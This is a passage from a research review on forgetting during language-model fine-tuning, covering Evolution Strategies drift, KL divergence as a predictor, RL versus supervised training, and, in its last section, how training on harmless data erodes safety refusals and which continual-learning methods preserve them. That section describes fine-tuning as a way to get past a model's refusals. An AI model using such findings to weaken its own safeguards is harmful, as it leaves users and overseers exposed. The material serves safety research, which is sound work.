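This small pull stops the random walk from spreading indefinitely. Without it, every step adds *s*² = α²/*N* to the variance of each weight's position. With a pull of fraction *c*, a variance of *V* becomes (1 − *c*)²(*V* + *s*²) after the next step. The pull removes a fixed share of the variance, so it removes more as the variance grows, until it cancels what each step adds. For a small *c*, this happens when *V* is about *s*²/(2*c*). At *c* = 0.005 that is 100*s*², the variance that 100 steps would produce without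 the pull, and the variance is almost the same after 500 steps as after 5,000.

The model keeps most of what it learns about the target task because the reward keeps pushing the weights in useful directions, making up for the 0.5% that each pull from the anchor takes away. In flat directions, the reward doesn't counteract the pull. The anchor limits drift in every weight, as the task itself seems to do in the rescaling layers.

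The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B after 500 steps on Countdown, with the spread over three runs in brackets. The distances in the last column come from the formulas above, for a model with 3 billion weights.

| Method | Change on Countdown | Change on HellaSwag | Average change on six prior tasks | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population of 30 | +45.3 (0.3) | −8.2 (9.0) | −5.2 (4.7) | 112 |
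| Population of 128 | +48.6 (0.9) | +0.5 (2.0) | −0.6 (1.9) | 54 |
| Population of 256 | +48.4 (1.1) | +0.1 (1.7) | +0.3 (1.8) | 38 |
| Population of 30 with AWD | +43.8 (0.7) | −0.7 (1.6) | −1.0 (2.4) | 50 |

The formulas predict that AWD with a population of 30 will end up about as far from the original weights as plain ES with a population of 128. Schweighofer and colleagues measured similar distances for the two methods, and similar amounts of forgetting.

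The averages for this model are not very precise because there were only three runs and the spreads were wide. The evidence from the Llama model is clearer. AWD reduced its loss on HellaSwag from 12.6 points (spread 2.0) to 2.8 (spread 0.7). But when the Llama model trained on ProofWriter, its loss on PIQA was larger with AWD (4.5 points) than without it (3.0), although both figures varied a lot between runs.

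AWD made training 1–2% slower because the computer has to keep a copy of the original weights in main memory and send them to the processor once per step. A population of 256, by contrast, requires scoring more than eight times as many copies of the model at every step. AWD also reduced the improvement on Countdown by 1.5 points, and a much stronger pull toward the original weights kept the model from learning the task properly.

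Unlike EWC, AWD pulls equally on all the weights. An equal pull kept Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network from learning its second task properly, but it works here, probably because fine-tuning a language model on Countdown requires very little movement. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, GRPO reached a similar accuracy to ES after moving the weights a distance of about 1. A pull can therefore remove most of the random movement and still allow the movement needed to learn the task.

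### Two replies from August 2026

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute the link between drift and forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on harder mathematics. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did, yet the models mostly kept their skills outside the training task. For the three GSM8K models, average accuracy on five other tasks changed by 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points. Given 32 attempts at each question, the models were slightly more likely to get at least one right after ES than before training, and slightly less likely after GRPO. Ba and colleagues suggest that Abdi and colleagues saw the effects of overfitting to a small training set.

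The random-walk law offers a simpler explanation. Ba and colleagues used a step size of 0.00025, half that of the earlier study, and a population of 32. Two passes through GSM8K's roughly 7,500 training problems in batches of 64 take about 234 steps. With these settings, a random walk would move the weights of a model of the same size about a third as far as in the experiments of Abdi and colleagues and of Schweighofer and colleagues, so the squared distance would be about a ninth as large. If damage is proportional to squared distance, an average loss of 5.2 points would shrink to about 0.6, which would be hard to detect.

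The models trained with ES also learned less than those trained with GRPO. ES changed accuracy on GSM8K by +2.9, +3.9 and −0.8 points, while GRPO changed it by +7.8, +7.0 and +0.5. The comparison therefore shows that weights can move fairly far without harm, but it doesn't show that ES can learn as much as GRPO without forgetting more.

Overfitting also doesn't easily explain the effect of population size. Schweighofer and colleagues used the same 200 Countdown examples for every population size, yet forgetting nearly vanished with larger populations. Accuracy on unseen Countdown puzzles stayed high throughout. A small training set may make forgetting worse, but it can't fully explain it.

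Ba and colleagues also took a model that ES had trained and returned the weights that had changed least to their original values. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they could reset 79% of the changed weights and lose only 0.4 of the roughly 3 points gained on GSM8K, so most of the individual changes had evidently done little for the task. This fits the random-walk account well. In any random walk, most weights move a little and a few move a lot, and the changes that remained still made up 84% of the total distance. Ba and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that a small subset of the weights is responsible for the gain. They do not report whether resetting the small changes improves other skills.

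They caution that ES might preserve skills unevenly over longer periods of repeated updates. Hoy and colleagues' four-task sequence gives some support for that concern.

The second reply, *Hyper-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), accepts that the random walk is a problem and tries to remove it. Gu and colleagues, five of whom also worked on the first reply, give their own proof that useless movements accumulate under ES. They first run GRPO for seven steps on each of several subsets of the data, which produces up to ten promising directions. An evolutionary method then searches only for the best way to combine them. For a model with half a billion weights, this leaves 960 numbers to search over, so the random movement has few directions to spread into. The combined models did about 1% better at mathematics than GRPO while using 10% fewer gradient updates. Gu and colleagues tested only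 mathematics, so it isn't known whether the method also reduces forgetting.

Neither paper tests AWD, and no independent replication of it appears to have been published.

### What this means for the strong claim

In these experiments, models that drifted less also forgot less, the opposite of what we would expect if drift protected old skills. This held for two quite different ways of reducing drift, neither of which lowered performance on the target task by much.

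Each has a possible confound. AWD reduces how far the weights drift, but it also pulls the model towards weights known to be good at the old tasks. That protection might hide any benefit from drift, a problem that also affected Si and Qin's experiment on holding activity still. A larger population has no such pull, but it gives a better estimate of which way to move, so it may change the useful part of the movement as well as the random part. A cleaner experiment would use a population of 256 and add enough pure noise to match the drift of a population of 30. If the forgetting came back, the noise would be the cause.

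Hoy and colleagues tested something close to random drift by moving a model's weights in random directions, which involves no learning. When the weights moved far enough, MMLU and IFEval scores fell about as much as they did along the ES direction. Random movement alone seems to be enough to damage general skills.

This is evidence against a benefit from unrestricted drift. Drift did help in Natrajan and Fitzgerald's simulation, but the simulation allowed only movements that left every stored memory intact. ES cannot apply this restriction because it has no access to the old tasks. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that the random walk might carry a model out of a mediocre solution where GRPO would get stuck. They have not tested this, and it would help the model learn the target task rather than retain the old ones.

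They also have not tested whether ES training weakens refusals, or whether AWD protects them. Cognizant plans to study safety behaviour next. AWD might help, since its anchor requires no examples of the behaviour it protects. But AWD reduces the weights' movement in every direction without preventing it in any, and the Qwen model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, still fell by 2.6 points with the anchor in place.

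## Distance in weights against change in behaviour: why reinforcement learning often forgets less

Under Evolution Strategies, the distance a model's weights had moved was a fairly good guide to forgetting, because nearly all the movement was random. Gradient-based training moves the weights in particular directions, so the same distance can cause very different amounts of forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore measure the change in a model's behaviour instead. They argue that forgetting depends on how much training changes the model's answers on the new task, and that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it changes those answers less.

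### Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers, which usually come from people or another model. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the model's own answers instead. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods to train the language model Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can in a simulator.

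The example answers for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, and those for chemistry from GPT-4o. The RL runs on the language model used GRPO, with a reward for success and no penalty on KL divergence. To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues tested the language model on six benchmarks: HellaSwag, MMLU, IFEval, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and HumanEval (writing short programs). They also tested whether the robot could still open and close drawers.

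Comparing one run of each method could mislead, because a higher learning rate can increase both learning and forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models at different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. As accuracy on the new task rose, old skills stayed almost level with RL but declined substantially with SFT. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of old skills. Using a larger model did not avoid the problem on chemistry, where SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

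Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, then tested it on the other two, on mathematics and on two safety data sets. When they trained the largest Llama model on Countdown, SFT raised accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the average on the other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points and the average on the other tasks by 0.5.

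### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for one measurement that would predict forgetting under any training method. They propose the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, with the starting model's distribution as the first argument, averaged over prompts from the new task. This would be convenient for developers because they can measure it during training without data from old tasks.

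To test the idea over many runs, the researchers used a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. An even digit could be given any even label and an odd digit any odd label, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The digit task therefore had many equally correct solutions, much as a question to a language model has many acceptable answers. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

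Suppose the starting network is given an even digit and assigns a probability of 0.16 to each even label and 0.04 to each odd one, so it is right 80% of the time. Training could reach 96% by raising every even label to 0.192 and lowering every odd one to 0.008, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.18. It could also reach 96% by raising the label "0" to 0.92 and lowering the other even labels to 0.01 each and the odd labels to 0.008 each, which gives a KL divergence of about 1.82, ten times as large. SFT on data that labels every even digit "0" pushes the network towards the second solution, while RL rewards all the even labels equally.

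When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Two ways of labelling the digits for SFT also gave the same curve. In the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy.

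### How other measurements compare

They also tested rival predictors on the small network:

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (greatest effect on any input to a layer) | 0.58 |
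| Straight-line distance between the output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Change in internal activity, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. The first result supports the weak claim about drift. The importance-weighted distance uses the Fisher information, as EWC does, so it requires data from the old task. KL divergence needs no such data and predicted forgetting much better. However, Shenfeld and colleagues report the full comparison only for the digit network, so we don't know whether KL divergence has as large an advantage in language models.

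Another theory was that RL protects old skills by changing only a few weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this sparsity came from rounding. They trained in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. In this format the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding a much smaller update to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. The rank of the weight change, the number of independent directions it uses, didn't explain the difference in forgetting either, because every method produced changes of full rank.

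RL changed the models' internal activity less than SFT did. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score that is 1 when the relations between neighbouring paragraphs are unchanged. RL-trained models scored 0.94 against the starting model, while SFT-trained models with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. The SFT-trained models also forgot more, but the runs did not all fall on a single curve relating forgetting to representational drift.

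### Supervised training on the closest correct labels

If KL divergence determines forgetting, SFT should do as well as RL when its labels require little change from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with an "oracle" that finds the correct distribution closest to the starting model's. It sets the probability of every wrong label to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. In the example above, it gives each even label a probability of 0.2.

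SFT on labels drawn from this distribution preserved more of the clothing task than RL did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off. These experiments are stronger evidence than the correlation, because Shenfeld and colleagues changed the labels deliberately and forgetting changed as they predicted. They conclude that the answers a model ends up giving matter more than the algorithm that trained it.

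Nobody can calculate the oracle distribution for a language model, because there are too many possible answers. But a developer can draw samples from it by having the starting model answer each question and keeping only the correct answers. Chen and colleagues did this in a method they call Self-SFT, which still caused severe forgetting. When they trained a Llama model with 1 billion weights on MMLU, Self-SFT lowered its average score on the other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO.

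This result counts against the idea that the right target distribution is enough. It is consistent with the KL law, because the Self-SFT model had moved much further from the starting model than the GRPO model had (a KL divergence of 39.3 against 4.1). One possible reason is that Self-SFT trained twice on at most five answers per question. This may have made those answers far too likely, whereas the oracle distribution would have kept many others. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the target task.

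### Why on-policy training stays close to the starting model

RL is on-policy because the model trains on answers it has just produced. RL can also learn from wrong answers by making them less likely, which ordinary SFT does not do. To separate these two features, Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry task to compare GRPO with a simpler on-policy method that learns only from correct answers, and SFT with a method that learns from fixed sets of right and wrong answers. Both on-policy methods forgot less and had smaller KL divergences than the other two, so learning from wrong answers was not the main reason RL forgot less.

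Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the middle two are correct. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling gives the correct ones probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so one is still twice as likely as the other. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that give only correct answers, this one is closest to the model's own in KL divergence. An RL step moves the model towards it, and the next step samples from the updated model. An outside teacher might supply a correct answer that the model would almost never give, which requires a much larger change.

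They also prove that, under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the closest correct solution that the model can represent. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, so the proof is a plausible explanation rather than a guarantee. The proof also puts the trained model's probabilities first in the KL divergence, whereas the law puts the starting model's first. Both orders predicted forgetting well in the digit experiment, but they can give very different values. If training almost eliminates an answer that the starting model often gave, the law's version can grow without limit while the proof's version stays fairly small.

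Chen and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. REINFORCE, an older RL method that doesn't compare rewards within a group, learned less than GRPO but usually caused about as little forgetting.

Chen and colleagues also tested how recent the model's own answers need to be. Self-SFT uses answers from the starting model throughout, and these become outdated as the model changes. When they generated new answers at the start of each epoch, supervised training reached about the same accuracy as ordinary SFT, or higher, with little or no forgetting. This is useful to developers because generating answers once per epoch can take much less compute than doing so at every step.

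### What the theory assumes

Chen and colleagues also simulated forgetting with a model whose outputs form two bell curves, one for old behaviour and one for new. SFT reduced the overlap with the old behaviour by 0.12 (on a scale where 1 is complete overlap) while learning most of the new behaviour. RL left the old curve mostly intact. But when the model had only one curve to cover both behaviours, RL lost slightly more of the old behaviour than SFT did (0.70 against 0.64). With two curves, RL also began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

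*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses this two-part model mathematically. Let β be the share of the model's outputs that belong to the old behaviour. If SFT sees only new data and the two behaviours do not overlap, its loss includes the term ln(1/(1 − β)), which falls from about 1.39 at β = 0.75 to about 0.29 at β = 0.25 and reaches zero only at β = 0. Training therefore keeps reducing the old share until it disappears, even if the model already represents both behaviours perfectly. Replay prevents this because, if a fraction λ of the training data is old, the loss is lowest at β = λ.

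The analysis of RL assumes a target distribution that contains some share α of the old behaviour, and the loss is lowest when the model's own share, β, equals α. Training can still disturb the old behaviour where it overlaps with the new one, but this effect shrinks exponentially with the distance between them.

This comparison favours RL because RL's target is assumed to contain the old behaviour and the SFT data lacks it. That assumption fits RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, but Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that the penalty usually mattered little. The two-part model also has no prompts. A real language model's answers depend on the prompt, so making chemistry answers more likely on chemistry prompts need not make other answers less likely on other prompts. The theory explains one way that SFT can erase old behaviour,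 but it does not fully explain why RL did so well in the experiments.

### Where the KL law breaks down

Chen and colleagues tested the KL law on their own models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. A straight line with that correlation accounts for about 27% of the variation. Some of their results for the smallest Llama model show how poorly KL divergence can compare different tasks:

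| Training | KL divergence | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 points (a gain) |
| Self-SFT on MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 points |
| SFT on MMLU | 48.4 | 28.9 points |
| SFT on Countdown | 1,254.7 | 24.2 points |

GRPO on Countdown moved the model further than either kind of supervised training on MMLU, yet it caused no forgetting. KL divergence predicts forgetting better within a task. Chen and colleagues report results for two models on three tasks, and in all six cases GRPO had a smaller KL divergence and caused less forgetting than either supervised method. But between the two supervised methods, the one with the larger KL divergence caused more forgetting in only two of the six cases. Much of the overall correlation may therefore reflect the large gap between RL and SFT. Chen and colleagues estimated each KL divergence from only 100 examples, which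 could have weakened the relationship.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested the KL law on models that were learning facts from documents. Their own method, context distillation, trains a model that cannot see a passage to match the probabilities of a copy that can. They compared ordinary fine-tuning and several variants on invented news stories and biomedical texts, then correlated KL divergence with drops in score on IFEval and a mathematics benchmark.

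On the news stories, all four correlations were positive, ranging from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical texts, three of the four were negative (−0.40, −0.54 and −0.55), meaning that models that had moved further tended to forget less. But each correlation came from only six models, and none was statistically significant at the 5% level, which for six models requires a correlation above about 0.81 or below about −0.81. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the law for this kind of training.

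In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) trained a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. One deliberately harsh SFT run damaged the model, even at mathematics. Nie then used the damaged model to teach a new student by on-policy distillation, in which the student begins an answer, the teacher continues it, and the student learns from the continuation.

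The two models drifted almost equally, by 0.01093 and 0.01092 on Nie's measure, but the damaged teacher kept only 83% of its original performance on TruthfulQA and MMLU, while the student kept 95%. An RL-trained model drifted slightly further than either (0.01098) but kept 99%. The student also scored higher than its teacher on GSM8K (46.6% against 42.0%), which suggests that training on its own partial answers helped it avoid some of the teacher's faults.

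Nie's result is limited evidence against *RL's Razor* because the experiment measured drift by comparing simple features of the words in the models' outputs, rather than by KL divergence. Two models can use similar words while giving very different probabilities to the right answer. The experiment also used only one small model. Still, it shows that a single number for how much a model's outputs have changed can leave most of the difference in forgetting unexplained.

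### Forgetting during reinforcement learning

On-policy training keeps each update close to the current model, but many small updates can still take a model far from where it started. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that RL can make a model forget problems from the data set it is training on. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when all the sampled answers earn the same reward, so the set of problems it can learn from changes as the model changes.

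To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues collected answers with above-average rewards from RL runs and used them for supervised training, in their original order for some models and shuffled for others. They measured forgetting as the gap between a model's best accuracy so far on each problem and its current accuracy, averaged over all problems. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. For a Llama model learning to code, the gap was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one.

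They then added replay to RL by mixing in the model's earlier correct answers. During ordinary RL on mathematics, the largest model they tested, Qwen3-8B, gained up to 28.2 points per problem on average but lost 17.5 of them by the end, for a net gain of 10.7. With replay, it gained 22.1 points but lost only 4.5, for a net gain of 17.6. Overall accuracy measures only the net gain, not how much the model learned and then lost.

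Forgetting can also stop RL from learning. On a set of number puzzles, ordinary RL stalled at 31.8% accuracy because the model no longer found any correct answers to problems it had once solved. With no successes to reward, it could not relearn them. Replay raised accuracy to 58.6%. A KL penalty was less reliable because it holds the model near its starting behaviour, so it cannot directly protect skills learned later in training.

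### Anchors that need no old data

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, found much larger losses in models that process both images and text. They trained Qwen models with 2, 4 and 8 billion weights on navigation, medical image questions or puzzles, then tested them on ten other benchmarks. After one RL run on the medical questions, accuracy at counting objects in pictures fell by 67% of its original value. Gains on other benchmarks offset losses like this, so the average over all ten could change little.

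RL caused much less forgetting in the four text-only models that Kumar and colleagues tested, so their results do not contradict the earlier language-model experiments. They do show that on-policy training is not enough to prevent forgetting. Kumar and colleagues also tried a KL penalty on prompts from the new task, which limits a quantity closely related to the one in the KL law, but the score on one benchmark still fell by 36% in the worst case. Their penalties were fairly weak, and a stronger one might have reduced forgetting further.

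Their remedy, content-free anchoring (CFA), constrains the model's outputs on random text. Before training, they run the original model on 1,280 sequences of random tokens and record a summary of its predictions at each position. During training, they penalise the model when its predictions on those sequences move away from the recorded ones. This method lets the weights move and needs no old examples. With CFA, the largest fall on any benchmark ranged from 0.1% to 9.1% across the nine combinations of model size and task. Every existing method they ran on all nine combinations lost at least 36% on some benchmark. Anchors made from real examples also limited the losses, though for the smallest model trained on navigation, the largest fall was 14.1% with real anchors and 3.5% with random ones.

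Random text used as anchors can protect an unrelated skill if the weight changes that would damage the skill also change the model's predictions on that text. Kumar and colleagues prove that the protection fails when a weight change affects the skill but not those predictions. They also conclude that random anchors cannot fully protect skills close to the new task, because learning the task may require changing the same behaviour.

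Kumar and colleagues compared this approach with limits on weight movement in a version of the digit and clothing experiment. Ordinary RL on the digits lowered clothing accuracy from 88.7% to 16.7%. The best of twelve methods that changed or limited the weight updates kept it at about half, while random anchors kept it at 86.4% and replay at 86.6%. Shenfeld and colleagues saw much slower forgetting with RL in their version, but their network had already learned some of the digit task before RL began, while Kumar and colleagues first trained theirs only on clothing. The difference in forgetting fits the simulation by Chen and colleagues, in which RL caused more forgetting when the new task was far from what the model could already do.

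### What a drift measurement can predict

Weight distance is most informative when two runs differ mainly in how much random movement they contain, as when Evolution Strategies is run with different population sizes. It is a poor way to compare training methods that move the weights in different directions. KL divergence is better for that, especially when the methods start from the same model and train on the same task. If the KL divergence is much larger than usual, a developer could reasonably treat it as a warning and run more tests on old skills.

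A small KL divergence on the new task does not show that the old skills are intact. In the two-weight network, moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) ruins task B without changing behaviour on task A. Likewise, KL divergence on chemistry prompts does not directly measure changes in how a model responds to harmful requests. It predicts forgetting only to the extent that changes on the new task usually come with changes elsewhere, and the evidence suggests that this relationship varies between tasks and training methods.

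Developers also can't tell from a single measure of drift which skills are at risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues found a better clue in the model's training history: later fine-tuning usually did the most damage to the skills that had improved most between pre-training and the finished model, such as following instructions, mathematics and coding. Across seven benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was at least 0.83 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Developers usually add refusal behaviour after pre-training too, so it may be similarly fragile.

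## Loss of refusals when a model is trained on harmless data, and ways to prevent it

Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and later training can make them forget this just as it can make them forget arithmetic. The loss of refusals is harder to notice because the model still writes fluently and ordinary users rarely ask for anything harmful.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on widely used collections of harmless instructions and answers, then tested both on 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers. Both models complied more often than before the training, though less often than after training on harmful examples.

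Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes for the loss of refusals. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which refusals fade because nothing in the new data maintains them. The other is a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, in which training on thousands of examples of doing what the user asks makes the model comply with everything. If the first is right, remedies for forgetting should also protect refusals, and later studies have tested this.

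### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, measured how far a model's weights can move in a random direction before it stops refusing harmful requests. They scaled the direction in each layer to the length of that layer's weight vector. They then moved the weights by up to half that length either way and tested the model on 80 harmful requests at each of 20 points.

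Peng and colleagues measured how reliably four chat models refused as their weights were moved away from the original values. The models had 7 or 8 billion weights and came from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. Close to the original weights, each model refused about as reliably as before, and the researchers call this region a "safety basin". Beyond a certain distance, refusals collapsed almost at once. Llama 2's scores on three academic subjects changed more gradually, and on two of them the model did slightly better a short distance from its original weights.

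A few of Llama 2's answers show that a model can lose its refusals without losing other skills, and vice versa. After a quarter step in one direction, the model solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly but began to carry out a harmful request. After a quarter step in the opposite direction, it refused the request but failed to solve the problem. After half a step in either direction, it produced nonsense.

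The basin supports the weak claim, since the weights can move some distance without any loss of refusals. It also suggests that slow drift could give very little warning before refusals are lost. Suppose each update moves the weights one step of fixed length in a random direction, and the edge of the basin is 20 steps away. The weights would typically need about 400 updates to reach it. After 100 updates they would be about halfway there, and a refusal test would give the same result as at the start. If every update moved the weights in the same direction, they would reach the edge in only 20 updates, with just as little warning. This is an inference from the shape of the basin, because Peng and colleagues traced actual training only on data that contained harmful examples.

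A developer could get earlier warning by also testing slightly altered copies of the model. Peng and colleagues do this to compute their VISAGE score, which is the average share of harmful requests that a model still refuses after random weight changes of up to half a step, excluding changes that destroy refusals completely. On a larger set of 520 harmful requests, all four original models complied with 2.5% or less, yet Llama 2 had a VISAGE score of 85 and Vicuna only 73. Llama 2 also kept slightly more of its refusals when both models were trained on the same harmful examples, although two models are too few to establish that the score predicts this.

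The width of the basin in random directions does not show how far training can safely move a model's weights. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, moving the weights along the direction that GRPO had taken did more damage than moving them equally far in a random direction. A basin could likewise be wide in almost every direction but narrow in the few that fine-tuning takes.

### Rebound towards pretrained behaviour

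Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pre-training. They compare the model to two springs joined end to end, a stiff one for the pre-training data set and a soft one for the much smaller set used to teach safe behaviour. Pulling on the pair stretches the soft spring more. In their theory, the change in the model's fit to each data set is inversely proportional to the size of that set. If pre-training used 10,000 times as much data as safety training, further training would change the fit to the safety data 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data.

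The theorem behind this comparison is about a model that fits the pre-training data, the safety data and the new data at once. Forgetting usually happens when a model trains on the new data alone, so the theorem does not directly describe it.

Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest, but lost their safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The decline later slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were already close to their pretrained behaviour. But unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so this test cannot show that harmless training would have the same effect.

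The two accounts are compatible, because Peng and colleagues describe how far a model can move before its refusals fail and Ji and colleagues describe which way training tends to move it. If both are right, successive updates would push the model towards the same edge of the region where its refusals hold, which would be worse for safety than a random walk. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that later training does the most damage to skills gained after pre-training, which also fits the rebound account.

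### Continual-learning methods applied to refusals

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, most directly tested whether remedies for forgetting protect refusals. They imitated a company that aligns a model and then fine-tunes it on a customer's data. They started with pretrained models and trained them on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful, included to discourage the models from refusing too much. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or on Python programming. All this fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights.

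They compared ordinary fine-tuning with six continual-learning methods:

- **Dark Experience Replay (DER)** stores harmful requests together with the raw scores that the aligned model gave to each possible next token. During later training, it penalises the model when its scores move away from the stored ones, which combines replay with distillation.
- **Refresh Learning** replays stored refusals, but before each training step it briefly undoes some of what the model has learned, to stop it memorising the old examples too closely.
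- **A-GEM** uses stored refusals to check each update. If the update would make refusals worse, A-GEM removes the conflicting part. For example, if training on mathematics would change two weights by (3, −1) but refusals need the second weight to rise, A-GEM changes the update to (3, 0).
- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** anchors the weights that matter most to the safety examples.
- **Learning without Forgetting (LwF)** stores no safety examples. In this version, it keeps the model's last layer of internal activity on the new data close to that of the aligned model.
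- **MagMax** trains normally and merges the weights afterwards. For each weight, it compares the total change from the pretrained model after safety training with the total change after the new task, and keeps the larger.

The main results are for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The compliance rate, usually called the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer, averaged over three test sets. An automatic safety classifier labeled the answers as safe or unsafe.

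| Method | Compliance after maths | Maths accuracy | Compliance after reviews | Review accuracy | Compliance after code | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
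| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

Alssum and colleagues chart the compliance rate before fine-tuning but don't state the number. It was presumably low, since the methods that replay the aligned model's behaviour ended below 1%. Training on 5,000 harmless mathematics problems was therefore enough to make the model comply with about two-thirds of harmful requests.

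The three methods that stored safety examples almost eliminated the loss of refusals, which is good evidence for treating it as forgetting. But this does not rule out a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as the cause, because replaying refusals would counteract that too. EWC protected refusals poorly after training on mathematics and badly limited learning on code.

On harmless data, A-GEM was arguably the best method, because it learned each task at least as well as DER did and had similar compliance rates. DER did better when harmful examples made up a tenth of the customer's data. Its compliance rates then ranged from 1.7% to 5.9%, compared with 6.8% to 16.6% for A-GEM and 76.7% to 86.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Alssum and colleagues conclude that DER had the best overall balance of safety and usefulness.

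DER also worked on two other models trained on mathematics. It reduced Mistral's compliance rate from 83.7% to 7.1% while lowering maths accuracy by only 1.6 points. On Gemma, which has 2 billion weights, compliance fell from 78.8% to 4.0% and accuracy rose slightly. DER stored 250 safety examples in the main mathematics experiment. Reducing that number to 50 raised compliance under the mixed data only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

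DER's main drawback is that models trained with it refused too many harmless requests. When the customer's data contained some harmful examples, these models refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests that looked harmful. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning refused about 1%, but they also complied with most harmful requests. The comparison doesn't include the aligned model before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether DER caused the unnecessary refusals or preserved a tendency the model already had.

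LwF appears to avoid this problem, with no more than 3% unnecessary refusals. But its compliance rates in the main results are identical with and without harmful training examples, at 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3% on the three tasks. An exact match on all three is very unlikely to occur by chance, so one set of figures may be a copying error. Relying on these low figures would also be risky because LwF's compliance rate rose to 55.6% when harmful examples made up a fifth of the mathematics data.

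These experiments also cover only one round of fine-tuning after fairly short safety training. A commercial model gets much more extensive safety training and may go through many later updates.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

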